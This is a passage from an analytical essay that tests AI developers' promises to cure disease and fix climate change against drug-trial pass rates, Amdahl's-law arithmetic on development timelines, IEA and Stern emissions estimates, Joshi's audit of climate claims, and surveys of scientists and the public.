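AlphaFold has still changed how researchers determine protein structures. Crystallographers, who work out a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, can start from a similar known structure instead of from nothing. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of Hill and Stein's findings, more than half of new structures without a close experimental relative now start from an AlphaFold prediction. So the Nobel-winning tool changed basic research within about three years but had no visible effect on early drug work, which comes many years before a treatment reaches patients. AlphaFold may still lead to cures, as Amodei expects, but not quickly.

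### How often AI-discovered drugs pass their trials

The figures usually quoted for drugs come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, which covered biotechnology companies built around AI. Their molecules passed phase 1 trials in 80–90% of cases and phase 2 in about 40%. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports that the analysis covered about two dozen molecules and that roughly half of all drugs have historically passed phase 1.

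A later count by the data firm PitchBook gave the same pass rates. However, AI-focused companies had completed just 10 trials, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. If the 40% pass rate for phase 2 comes from 10 trials, it represents four successes, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%. Estimates of the historical phase 2 average also vary, from about 40% in the 2024 analysis to about 33% in the FDA's general guide, which AIAIAI.FYI cites, and 29% from PitchBook. Depending on the benchmark, the phase 2 pass rate for AI-discovered drugs ranges from average to about a third better than average.

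The phase 1 result is harder to attribute to luck. AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but much less good at choosing what those molecules should do. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target in the body to a lock. As Hindustan Times explained her point, most drugs that fail in trials fit their targets well but open the wrong locks.

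Companies also choose which proteins to target. A drug against a protein that other firms have already blocked in patients is more likely to pass a safety trial, whether or not AI designed it. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes against each of the eight most popular targets, and expects AI to make the crowding worse. A high pass rate among such drugs would not show that AI could achieve the same rate for a disease nobody understands.

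The label "AI-discovered" is another problem. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, reports that the 2024 analysis gave it to only 67 of 6,147 drugs in clinical development. But Namshik Han, a Cambridge professor who co-founded an AI drug company, told The Verge that AI is in use at "every single stage of drug discovery". If every large drugmaker uses AI somewhere, comparing AI companies with the industry average means comparing them with other companies that use AI.

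A loose label also makes it easy to claim the successes and forget the failures. Software from the company Schrödinger helped to produce zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill that did well in phase 3. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that no AI-discovered drug had got through phase 3 by the middle of 2025. Counting zasocitinib would change AI's phase 3 record from no successes to one. But a count that includes it should also include another Schrödinger drug, SGR-2921, which the company halted in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

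### The arithmetic of acceleration

According to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), a drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and clinical trials take nearly 7.5 of those years on average. If AI made discovery instant, the trials would still take about 7.5 years, so a drug at the low end of that range would arrive about 1.6 times as fast (12 ÷ 7.5).

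Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If the part of a job that takes a share f of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Here f is 4.5/12, or 0.375. However large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/0.625, which is 1.6. A superintelligence that designed the perfect molecule in a second would hit the same limit as a merely excellent chemist who did it in a week.

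Even a 1.6-fold speed-up is slightly optimistic, because the other 4.5 years include animal tests and the FDA's review, which now takes about 10 months. With the review kept, the process would take 8.3 years, a 1.4-fold speed-up. AI would have to shorten the trials to speed it up further.

How much this matters depends on the deadline. Amodei gave one in a video for investors on November 10, 2026, when he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as NDTV quoted him. The table counts back from November 2036, assuming instant discovery and a 10-month review.

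| Length of trials | Years from idea to approval | Speed-up | Latest start of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years, as now | 8.3 | 1.4 | July 2028 |
| A fifth shorter | 6.8 | 1.8 | January 2030 |
| Half as long | 4.6 | 2.6 | April 2032 |
| One year | 1.8 | 6.6 | January 2035 |

At today's pace, every treatment needed to end these diseases would have to enter phase 1 within 20 months of the promise. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could cut the time in trials by more than 20%, for example by finding suitable patients faster. That would move that deadline to about January 2030. Both deadlines allow only enough time for approval. A disease becomes a relic of the past some years later, when factories have made enough of the drug and doctors have given it to nearly everyone who needs it.

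These are averages, and good drugs can take less time. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and if the FDA approves it early next year, it will have taken about seven years. China's Mprosevir went from discovery to the end of its trials in half that time. But the promise covers four large groups of illnesses, some of them chronic, and keeping it would require developing nearly all of their treatments as quickly as these exceptions.

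Most of the treatments would also fail, since only 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach approval. If 28 drugs for the same disease were tested at once, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.921²⁸, or 90%. Narasimhan, the Novartis chief on Anthropic's board, hopes that AI can raise the approval rate from 8% to 12%, and 18 drugs would then give the same 90% chance. The better phase 1 results alone could raise the rate about as much. If 85% of drugs passed phase 1 instead of 50%, and later pass rates stayed the same, the approval rate would rise from 7.9% to about 13%.

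The calculation for many drugs assumes that they succeed or fail independently. But a hundred drugs against one popular target will all fail if the theory behind the target is wrong, so the chance of success depends on the number of different good ideas about the disease. A higher success rate and more candidates both make it more likely that a drug will be ready by 2036, provided that its trial starts in time, but neither shortens the trial of a drug that works.

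Amodei could fairly object that his forecast is about the rate of progress, not the time each drug takes. Even with trials as long as today's, ten times as many drugs could be approved each year if more candidates entered development, although approvals would rise only once the first larger group finished trials. At a 12% approval rate, this would need about 6.6 times as many candidates. Roughly 40,000 drugs would then be in development at once, instead of about 6,000, all competing for patients and doctors.

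Anthropic's aims for speeding up drug development have changed. In October 2025, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads its life-sciences work, said AI could not speed up clinical trials (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By 2026, the company wanted to make the entire research and development timeline ten times shorter, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). That would cut a 12-year timeline to a little over 14 months, including discovery, trials and review. If Kauderer-Abrams was right that AI cannot speed up trials, the whole process could be at most 1.6 times as fast.

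Even if a drug must spend eight years in trials and review, finding it a month sooner still brings it to patients a month sooner. This stops being true when trial places run out, because an extra candidate then only makes the queue longer. So a developer who wants to release a model early for the sake of cures has to show that good candidates are scarcer than places to test them. That seems unlikely for the eight targets in Booth's count, but it may well be true for diseases with no good target.

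### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Isomorphic Labs has no pass rates yet because it has no drug in trials. As of July 2025, the company planned to take its own drugs through early human trials and then license them to others (Fortune, 2025). It had raised $600 million that April in its first round of outside funding.

On November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion in funding. It reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology and said the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials", but gave no start date for them. With weeks left in the year, the company looks likely to miss its target of starting a first trial in 2026.

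A delay of a few months would be ordinary for a drug company and is weak evidence about the science. It matters more for Hassabis's larger forecast. If a first drug entered trials in January 2027 and took the average time, approval would come in the spring of 2035, ten years after his *60 Minutes* interview about the end of disease. At historical rates, that drug would have about an 8% chance of approval. Isomorphic could get several drugs approved in a decade, which would be very good by industry standards, and still be nowhere near its mission of solving all disease.

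### What the drugmakers say, and what they stand to lose

Drug company executives have harshly criticized the promised dates. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, recalled a technology executive's claim that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years and called it "complete BS". He said Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to work through its data on 10,000 compounds and none produced a working drug, as Rawat reports in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. "It just doesn't work by itself," he added, as quoted by Johnson in *Drug CEOs Balk at AI Hype on New Drugs*.

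The 50 failures prove less than they seem to. Working drugs are so rare that if each company had a 5% chance of finding one, there would still be an 8% chance that all 50 would fail. Leiden did not say how many drugs 50 teams of human chemists would have found in the same data. Vertex has published neither the rules of the test nor its dates, so some of the companies may have used models that are now years out of date. Leiden's evidence counts strongly against firms that claim to deliver finished drugs from a computer, but less against his own more moderate view, which newmoney's *Θα θεραπεύσει η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη τον καρκίνο σε 10 χρόνια;* reported, that AI is useful to scientists as a co-pilot.

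Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, was more polite in his reply on X to Amodei's November promise, writing that it would be amazing but was not likely. He argued that the map of biology was still largely blank and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", according to Kalinic in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. These are separate objections. Proof in patients takes a long time even for a drug that works, as the arithmetic above shows. And because so much of biology is still unknown, researchers often do not know what to target, which would explain the ordinary phase 2 results.

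OpenAI's own paper contains the best historical support for doubts about these promises. Since 1950, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold. Over the same period, chemists became 800 times as efficient at making compounds, and DNA sequencing improved a billionfold. Past improvements in early research tools, though enormous, therefore did not make drugs cheaper to develop. AI could be different if it also helps with the later stages, where most of the time and money go.

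Safety is one such opening. Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey says that about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages come from unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which current AI models struggle to predict. If AI could prevent these failures and every rescued drug were approved, the overall approval rate would rise from 7.9% to about 18%. That figure is an upper limit, since some rescued drugs would fail for other reasons, but preventing these failures would help patients more than designing molecules for familiar targets faster.

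Drugmakers have interests too. The Business Times' *AI's billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans* reported that executives at an industry conference in November worried that AI companies would turn from allies into rivals. Established drugmakers are good at running trials and dealing with regulators, so they benefit if investors believe this is the hard part of developing a drug. They also buy AI services and have no reason to promote the companies that sell them.

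Drug companies' spending is better evidence of what their executives believe. Lilly has agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, and it and the chipmaker Nvidia plan to invest up to $1 billion together over five years, according to wallstreet-online's *KI soll Krebs heilen*. Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks, evidently thinks AI has some use. But Lilly is paying Insilico only $115 million up front, about 4% of the total. AstraZeneca, whose chief executive has also doubted that AI will cure cancer, is paying Insitro $40 million up front out of a possible total of about $1.5 billion. In both deals, the rest depends on results. Drug companies often structure deals this way, but the terms fit Ricks's public view that AI is worth betting on and that most of the risk is still to come.

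Narasimhan has interests on both sides, since Novartis also works with Isomorphic. He told the Financial Times that AI already saves up to two of the four years that Novartis spends on discovery, according to ynet's *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*. He forecasts that developing a drug will take eight years instead of 12, which would be 1.5 times as fast. If discovery gets no faster, the other two years would have to be cut from the later stages. Yet he sees no way around testing in animals and then in people for the foreseeable future, because scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the body. His forecast is therefore ambitious, although newspapers present him as a sceptic.

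### Amodei's admission and his newer promise

In a July 2026 interview with STAT, a health news site, Amodei acknowledged that AI had not yet reached the point of producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them, and the infrastructure around research, as IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reported. This is consistent with his 2024 essay, which predicted that pace only after powerful AI arrives. But the tenfold rate, the essay's central number, was still a forecast in 2026, the earliest year he had named for such an AI.

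His public forecasts became bolder after the interview. In August he wrote on X that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years, "as crazy as it may sound", even to biologists like he used to be. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* quoted the post alongside the company's prospectus for investors, where the company says only that AI could "potentially" cure such diseases. He also hoped for "some early glimmers in the coming months", according to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026). The forecast in the November video, "less than a decade", counts from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI, which makes it much riskier than the essay's prediction but easier to check.

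The developers' strongest reply is that the pipeline record, like the completed trials, reflects old tools. This is fair, but it also means that no pass rates yet support the promise. If a frontier model designed a drug this month and the drug took the average time, the FDA would approve it in about April 2035, roughly a year and a half before Amodei's deadline.

Phase 2 trials will give an answer sooner. The FDA's guide allows several months for phase 1 and up to two years for phase 2, so the first sizeable group of drugs from today's models could have phase 2 results by about 2030. If 70% of them passed against untried targets, Leiden and Ricks would have to reconsider the blank map, although the long trials would remain. A pass rate of 35% would mean that AI was still designing better drugs for the wrong targets.

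## Climate: estimated savings, checked claims and AI's own emissions

The climate promises differ from the medical ones because AI itself adds to climate change. A drug-design model that never finds a drug does not cause disease, but a data centre that runs on gas emits carbon dioxide whether or not its AI helps the climate. Developers who cite climate change as a reason to build AI therefore have to claim that it will prevent more emissions than it causes.

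Hassabis has made that claim, and Altman expects AI to fix the climate eventually. Google said that AI could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, and compared this to the European Union's annual emissions. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) found in *The AI Climate Hoax* that Google was still using the figure in an April 2025 policy paper aimed at the EU.

### Schmidt's bet

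Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, used the same hope in October 2024 to argue against restraining AI. He admitted that gains in efficiency would be "swamped by the enormous needs of this new technology", as quoted by TechSpot. But he thought the world would miss its climate goals anyway, because "we're not organized to do it", and he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". If he is right, restraining AI would do almost nothing to help meet those goals and might prevent it from finding a solution.

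In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Gary Marcus pointed out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, and asked whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet. Schmidt also co-founded Bolt, which, according to Fortune (2026), plans data centres in West Texas with their own power plants, starting with natural gas and adding renewables and perhaps nuclear power later. These interests are a good reason to check his argument against the numbers, though they don't make it wrong.

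### Two estimates of what AI could save

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its 32 member governments on energy, published a widely quoted estimate of the emissions AI could save. For its April 2025 report, "Energy and AI", the IEA took documented cases in which existing AI tools had saved energy and calculated the effect if whole industries adopted them. For example, AI control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of the energy a building uses, and better routes and driving make vehicles 5 to 10% more efficient. Across industry, transport and buildings, such savings could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. That is three to four times what the IEA expects the world's data centres to emit that year.

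The IEA said this was a possibility, not a forecast. It saw "no momentum" that would ensure adoption on such a scale, and it warned that the total effect in 2035 could be marginal. The agency's April 2026 update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), explains that its long-term energy scenarios include data centres' electricity use but leave out the savings from AI, because the evidence for the savings is much weaker.

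Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, and his colleagues reached a much higher figure in *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025), published in *npj Climate Action*. They estimated that AI could prevent 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2035 in three sectors alone. They rated low-carbon products, such as meat substitutes, on price, appeal and availability, and used the history of similar products to turn each rating into a market share. They then judged how much AI would improve each rating by 2035. A small improvement at the right time can raise sales a great deal, because new products tend to spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again. For electricity and vehicles, they also estimated how much more efficient AI would make the technology itself.

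| Sector | What AI is supposed to do | Billion tonnes saved a year by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Get up to 20% more output from solar and wind power | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Help people share vehicles and make electric ones cheaper | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

Nearly all of the range comes from food. In the most optimistic case, substitutes take 27 to 50% of the market for meat and dairy, compared with 8 to 14% without AI. Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could find proteins with a better taste and texture, but whether half the world's dairy customers would then switch depends on their habits. The electricity estimate is also generous. AI can reduce the power wasted when the grid has no room for it, but night and cloud are the main limits on solar output.

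The result depends on these assumptions. Stern and colleagues expect data centres to emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes in 2035. Without the meat and dairy substitutes, the savings would be about 2.3 billion tonnes, still more than the data centres would emit. Without the extra solar and wind output as well, the savings would be only 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, and AI could easily cause more emissions than it saves.

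Stern and colleagues criticise earlier estimates by Google with the consultancy BCG, and by Microsoft with PwC, because AI providers produced them without peer review and did not fully disclose their methods. Their own study passed peer review, but its data are not public either and are held by the consultancy Systemiq, where some of the authors work. Stern (2024) had already argued in *Green and intelligent*, a guest post on Google's website with the same main title as the study, that AI could give the world a chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C. The study is therefore slightly less independent of the industry than readers might assume from its academic publisher, though this doesn't discredit it.

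Both estimates describe how much emissions could fall if people adopted AI tools widely. Neither the IEA nor Stern and colleagues measured reductions close to this size.

### Joshi's audit of the claims

Joshi audited the evidence that companies and institutions give for such savings. Six environmental organisations, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth US, commissioned the audit and published it in February 2026, just before an international AI summit in Delhi. Joshi chose eight prominent sources: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the study by Stern and colleagues, Google's 2025 environmental report, and four publications by Microsoft or its staff. He found 154 claims that some use of AI would reduce emissions and recorded what each one cited.

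| Evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic papers | 26% |
| Corporate publications | 29% |
| Media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| Nothing | 36% |

The organisations announced in a press release, Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), that 74% of the claims were "unproven". But that figure is the share of claims that did not cite a published academic paper. Joshi did not test whether the claims were true, and a factory's own measurements may be right even if no journal has published them.

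Joshi's findings on individual claims are more damaging. Google's figure of 5 to 10% came from a BCG report, which relied on the firm's own 2021 blog post. That post based the figure on BCG's "experience with clients". The IEA's report said that AI could prevent up to half of building material waste, citing the website of a company that sells construction estimates. Joshi found no primary evidence on that website.

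Google also wrote that its Solar API, a tool that maps how much solar power a roof could produce, would help its partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes through the panels they installed in 2024. It compared this with the roughly 1,000 tonnes emitted by running the tool that year. But the 6 million tonnes includes savings from panels that people would have installed without the tool, so it exaggerates the tool's effect. Even if only one installation in 100 depended on the tool, it would still have prevented 60,000 tonnes, 60 times its own emissions.

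Only four of the 154 claims concerned generative AI for general use, meaning tools like ChatGPT that produce text, images or video. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft document. One of them, listed under the heading "empower the sustainability workforce", was that GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code up to 55% faster. Joshi found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions.

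The other 150 claims, or 97%, concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI. His definition is broad enough to include a chatbot trained only on the reports of the United Nations' climate panel. Counting claims also gives a tiny saving the same weight as a huge one. Even under a stricter definition, though, generative AI would probably account for a small share of the claims.

Joshi goes too far when he concludes that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis". His audit excluded the models that produce the billion-tonne totals, so he cannot have refuted them. He also describes Stern and colleagues' finding as a 36% reduction in global emissions, but they found that AI would bring three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path for cutting emissions.

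According to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, Google replied that its estimates rest on "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science". Google did not explain in that reply why it credited the solar tool with so much. Microsoft declined to comment, and the IEA did not respond.

### What the companies emit

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Microsoft's emissions had grown by 29% since 2020, mainly because it was building data centres for AI. The company had pledged to become carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon from the air than it emits. Google's emissions had risen by 48%, according to Elsayed-Ali (2025). Emissions and water use are still rising at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to the companies' latest environmental reports (Axios, *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*, 2026).

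These figures are hard to compare because the companies disclose different things. A company can also run a data centre on gas-fired electricity, buy certificates from a wind farm elsewhere and report lower emissions. Joshi found that most of the large technology companies are moving away from their climate targets even after such deductions. He also notes that Google, Microsoft and Meta do not publish how much of their growth in energy use comes from AI.

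Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centres built for AI rose by 50%. The IEA expects total data-centre consumption to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

Technology companies also signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and they are backing new nuclear and geothermal plants. But because grid connections are slow, data-centre developers in the United States are planning their own gas plants.

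The companies' emissions are some of the better evidence on whether a stated aim influences decisions, because pursuing this aim required sacrifices that outsiders can measure. The clean-power contracts suggest that the climate pledges had some effect, although companies also need the electricity. But Microsoft kept building data centres when they conflicted with its climate pledge.

### Where the balance turns

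One can combine the IEA's figures to see how many of the savings have to materialise before AI helps the climate. In 2035, the potential savings are 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Data centres would emit about 350 million tonnes in the IEA's central projection, or up to 500 million if AI use grows rapidly, as IEA staff wrote in RiEnergia. Let a be the share of the potential savings that people achieve. The net saving in millions of tonnes is then

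1,400 × a − 350

which is zero when a is 350/1,400, or 25%. With rapid growth, the balance turns at 500/1,400, or about 36%.

| Share of the potential achieved | Savings (million tonnes) | Net effect, central projection | Net effect, rapid growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 1,050 saved | 900 saved |
| 50% | 700 | 350 saved | 200 saved |
| 25% | 350 | None | 150 added |
| 10% | 140 | 210 added | 360 added |

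This calculation overstates AI's emissions, because much of the roughly 180 million tonnes that data centres already emit each year comes from work unrelated to AI, such as email, video and banking. If AI has to offset only the growth above that level, it breaks even at 12% of the potential savings, or at 23% with rapid growth. However, e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out that the IEA's figure leaves out the emissions from making chips, steel and cement for the data centres. Including them would raise the break-even point.

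Even a quarter of the savings would be hard to achieve, because AI can only optimise machines that send it data, and many do not. Spencer and Singh report that about 43% of the world's electricity meters and just over a quarter of its cars are digitally connected. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. In many countries, regulators also let utilities earn a fixed return on what they build, so a utility can make more money from a new power line than from software that makes the line unnecessary. Most successes so far have been single projects, and Spencer and Singh expect AI in the energy sector to remain largely at the pilot stage unless governments remove these barriers.

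Savings can also cause new consumption, which economists call a rebound effect. If AI makes driverless taxis cheap, people may take them instead of the bus. If AI makes the whole economy more productive, people will have more money to spend on things that use energy. Spencer and Singh estimate that this economic growth could raise world energy demand by 6 to 19 exajoules in 2035. They put the potential savings from AI at 13.5 exajoules, about as much energy as Indonesia uses in a year. Growth alone could therefore cancel the savings even if people adopted all the tools.

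Spencer and Singh warn against adding these effects into a single total, because some are far less certain than others. Extra demand would do little harm to the climate if clean sources met it, and it would come with higher incomes. But nobody can say yet whether AI will reduce the world's emissions overall.

### Which AI does the saving

The net calculation also counts all AI together, although the savings and the emissions come mostly from different kinds of AI. Wind forecasting is one use of AI that can produce savings. Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so when they don't know how much wind to expect, they keep fossil-fuel plants ready as a reserve and sometimes have to switch turbines off. Better forecasts reduce both. In Chile, an AI model that is up to 15% more accurate than the previous standard has helped the grid take in more wind power.

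Models like this are usually small, and according to Spencer and Singh they typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models, which are the main cause of the growth in data centres' electricity use. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional web search in the world, they would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume. Making videos, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple query. The energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet total consumption keeps rising, so Schmidt has been right so far about efficiency.

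Joshi cites scenarios from the engineering company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. If the same ratio held in 2035 and AI caused all of the data centres' 350 million tonnes of emissions, traditional AI would be responsible for only 23 to 50 million tonnes, which 2 to 4% of the potential savings would offset. Generative AI would be responsible for the remaining 300 million tonnes or more, and developers would have to justify those emissions by what generative AI itself achieves.

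David Rolnick, who co-founded the nonprofit Climate Change AI, says of the AI that helps the climate and the AI that uses the energy, "We can have the former without the latter." The same argument applies to disease, where specialised models might deliver many of the cures, but it is stronger for climate because the tools already exist.

The two kinds of AI overlap somewhat. The transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, has improved predictions of how new materials will behave, and engineers increasingly use language models to search their data. The IEA's estimate also leaves out breakthroughs that AI might bring in the next decade. At one American laboratory, AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual simulations, and one candidate might cut the lithium in a battery by about 70%. A frontier model might one day run such a project from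 start to finish, much as Claude ran a protein-design project. This is the best climate argument for frontier models, but it depends on discoveries not yet made.

### Discovery and construction

A better battery reduces emissions only once factories make it and people use it in place of something dirtier. Amodei asks whether progress in biology is limited by a shortage of intelligence, but solar and wind power are mostly held back by other things. Stern and colleagues themselves expect AI to have a minimal effect on how many solar panels and wind turbines people install, because these are already cheap and attractive. The obstacles are more often slow permits, equipment shortages and long queues for grid connections. AI can help a little by getting more capacity out of existing power lines, but data centres also compete with clean energy projects for grid connections, transformers and money.

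Schmidt's own explanation, that the world is missing its climate goals because it is "not organized", also suggests that it lacks political agreement more than knowledge. He does not explain how AI would supply that agreement. He could reply that cheap technology makes agreement easier. Solar power spread much faster once it became cheap, and an AI that found an equally cheap way to make steel or cement without emissions would spare governments some hard choices.

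Schmidt's claim that restraint would achieve little is better supported. Data centres produce about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuels today and would produce about 1% in 2030 under the IEA's central projection, so even closing them all would barely affect the climate. But widespread adoption of today's AI tools would save only about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, which the IEA calls "far smaller than what is needed", as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Schmidt's bet on AI solving climate change therefore depends on future discoveries, and no one has given a credible probability for them.

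There are also options besides choosing between AI and restraint. Stand.earth, one of the groups behind Joshi's audit, wants companies to supply new data centres with new, local renewable power before they open. That would raise costs and delay some projects, but researchers could still look for better batteries. To reject this proposal on climate grounds, Schmidt would have to show that the discoveries he hopes for cannot wait until the clean power is ready.

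## Surveys of scientists and the public

The discoveries that Schmidt and Amodei hope for depend on researchers, many of whom now use AI every day. These researchers can report where AI saves them time, but not whether it will end a disease. The public can't judge the science either, though polls can show whether people who expect the benefits also want AI to arrive sooner, and whether they trust the companies that promise those benefits.

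### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Google and Google DeepMind ran the study with the research group MIT FutureTech, and 15 of the 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind. Google sells AI and so benefits from reports of large time savings.

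The scientists estimated the saving themselves, and nobody timed the same work with and without AI. They also came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users, as Hall (2026) pointed out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Even if their estimates are right, the saving is small compared with the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicts for biology. A scientist who did 45 hours' work in 38 would be working about 1.2 times as fast. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. Someone in that group who saved seven hours would have less than five and a quarter left.

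Extra desk time leads to discoveries only if someone can test the ideas. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the later ones hold research back. This fits the drug records, in which trials take most of the time. But more than half of the scientists did not report such a shift, and Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that only about a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint.

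Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine whether the ideas in the longer queue were good, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most reported broader research agendas. This is awkward for Amodei, who credits most progress in biology to a few discoveries that often came from small, unfashionable projects. A tool that doubled the number of safe projects might add very little to that kind of progress.

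The scientists in the study used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants. They used language models mostly for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models to make predictions and generate data, so neither could easily replace the other. This weakens the idea that researchers need only specialised models, but it is a poor reason to hurry the next frontier model, because the scientists were describing help they already get from existing ones.

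### Scientists who use AI without liking it

OpenAI's own study had a much more optimistic result. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, November 2026) reported that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. But the study covered academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, which leaves out most people who tried the product and gave up on it. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

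A poll of 1,907 scientists by the journal *Nature*, reported by BizPac Review (2026) in June, found more negative views. Almost 48% felt negative about AI and 30% felt positive. In the same poll, 23% thought AI was currently having a good effect on scientific research and 31% thought the effect was bad.

These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI asked about the future speed of discovery in the respondent's own field, while *Nature* asked about AI's present effect on research in general. A biologist could finish papers faster, expect colleagues to do the same, and still think AI is filling journals with bad work.

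Rapid adoption doesn't necessarily mean that scientists expect AI to improve their work. Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 survey of researchers around the world in which 58% used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Nearly 60% of the scientists in the *Nature* poll believed they would fall behind without AI tools, which is a reason to use them whether or not they improve the science.

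R&D World's *New survey shows just 1% report AI’s value in the wet lab* covers a poll about AI in drug research. The Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences nonprofit, polled professionals at its conference in London. The 1% appears to come from a question about which teams benefited most from AI, so people who chose another team may still find AI useful in the wet lab, where researchers handle chemicals and living material. Some 54% named the teams that prepare regulatory submissions and reports, 21% named research analysis and 13% named automated workflows and experiments.

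Scientists can report reliably on how they spent last week, but they have no comparable knowledge of what an AI will be able to do in 2035. Near-unanimity among ChatGPT users does not make a forecast true, and neither does the scepticism of some respondents to the *Nature* poll.

### Medicine as the exception

In two surveys in 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Centre asked American adults what impact AI would have on various areas over the next ten years. In February and March, 57% of 1,330 respondents expected a positive impact on "medical research and discoveries" and 16% a negative one, according to the centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 13 areas the two surveys covered, this was the only one where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. In June and July, 15% of 1,320 respondents expected a positive impact on environmental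 protection and 48% a negative one.

People are much less optimistic about AI when the question doesn't mention medicine. In the same spring survey, 17% expected AI's overall impact on the United States to be positive, and 42% expected it to be negative. The Next Web (2026) describes a similar gap in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey. In that survey, 44% of the public expected AI to have good effects on medical care, but 17% expected it to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts.

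Public opinion also varies with the kind of medical benefit. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Americans were divided about AI's impact on health care. Perhaps people like the idea of using AI to discover drugs more than that of using chatbots in clinics. Amodei includes mental illness in his list of diseases to be ended, but only 17% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be good for mental health and well-being, while 48% expected it to do harm.

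A positive impact on medical research is also far less than a cure for cancer, so the 57% figure does not show whether Amodei is right that most people find the cancer promise deceptive.

### Wanting the cures and a slower pace

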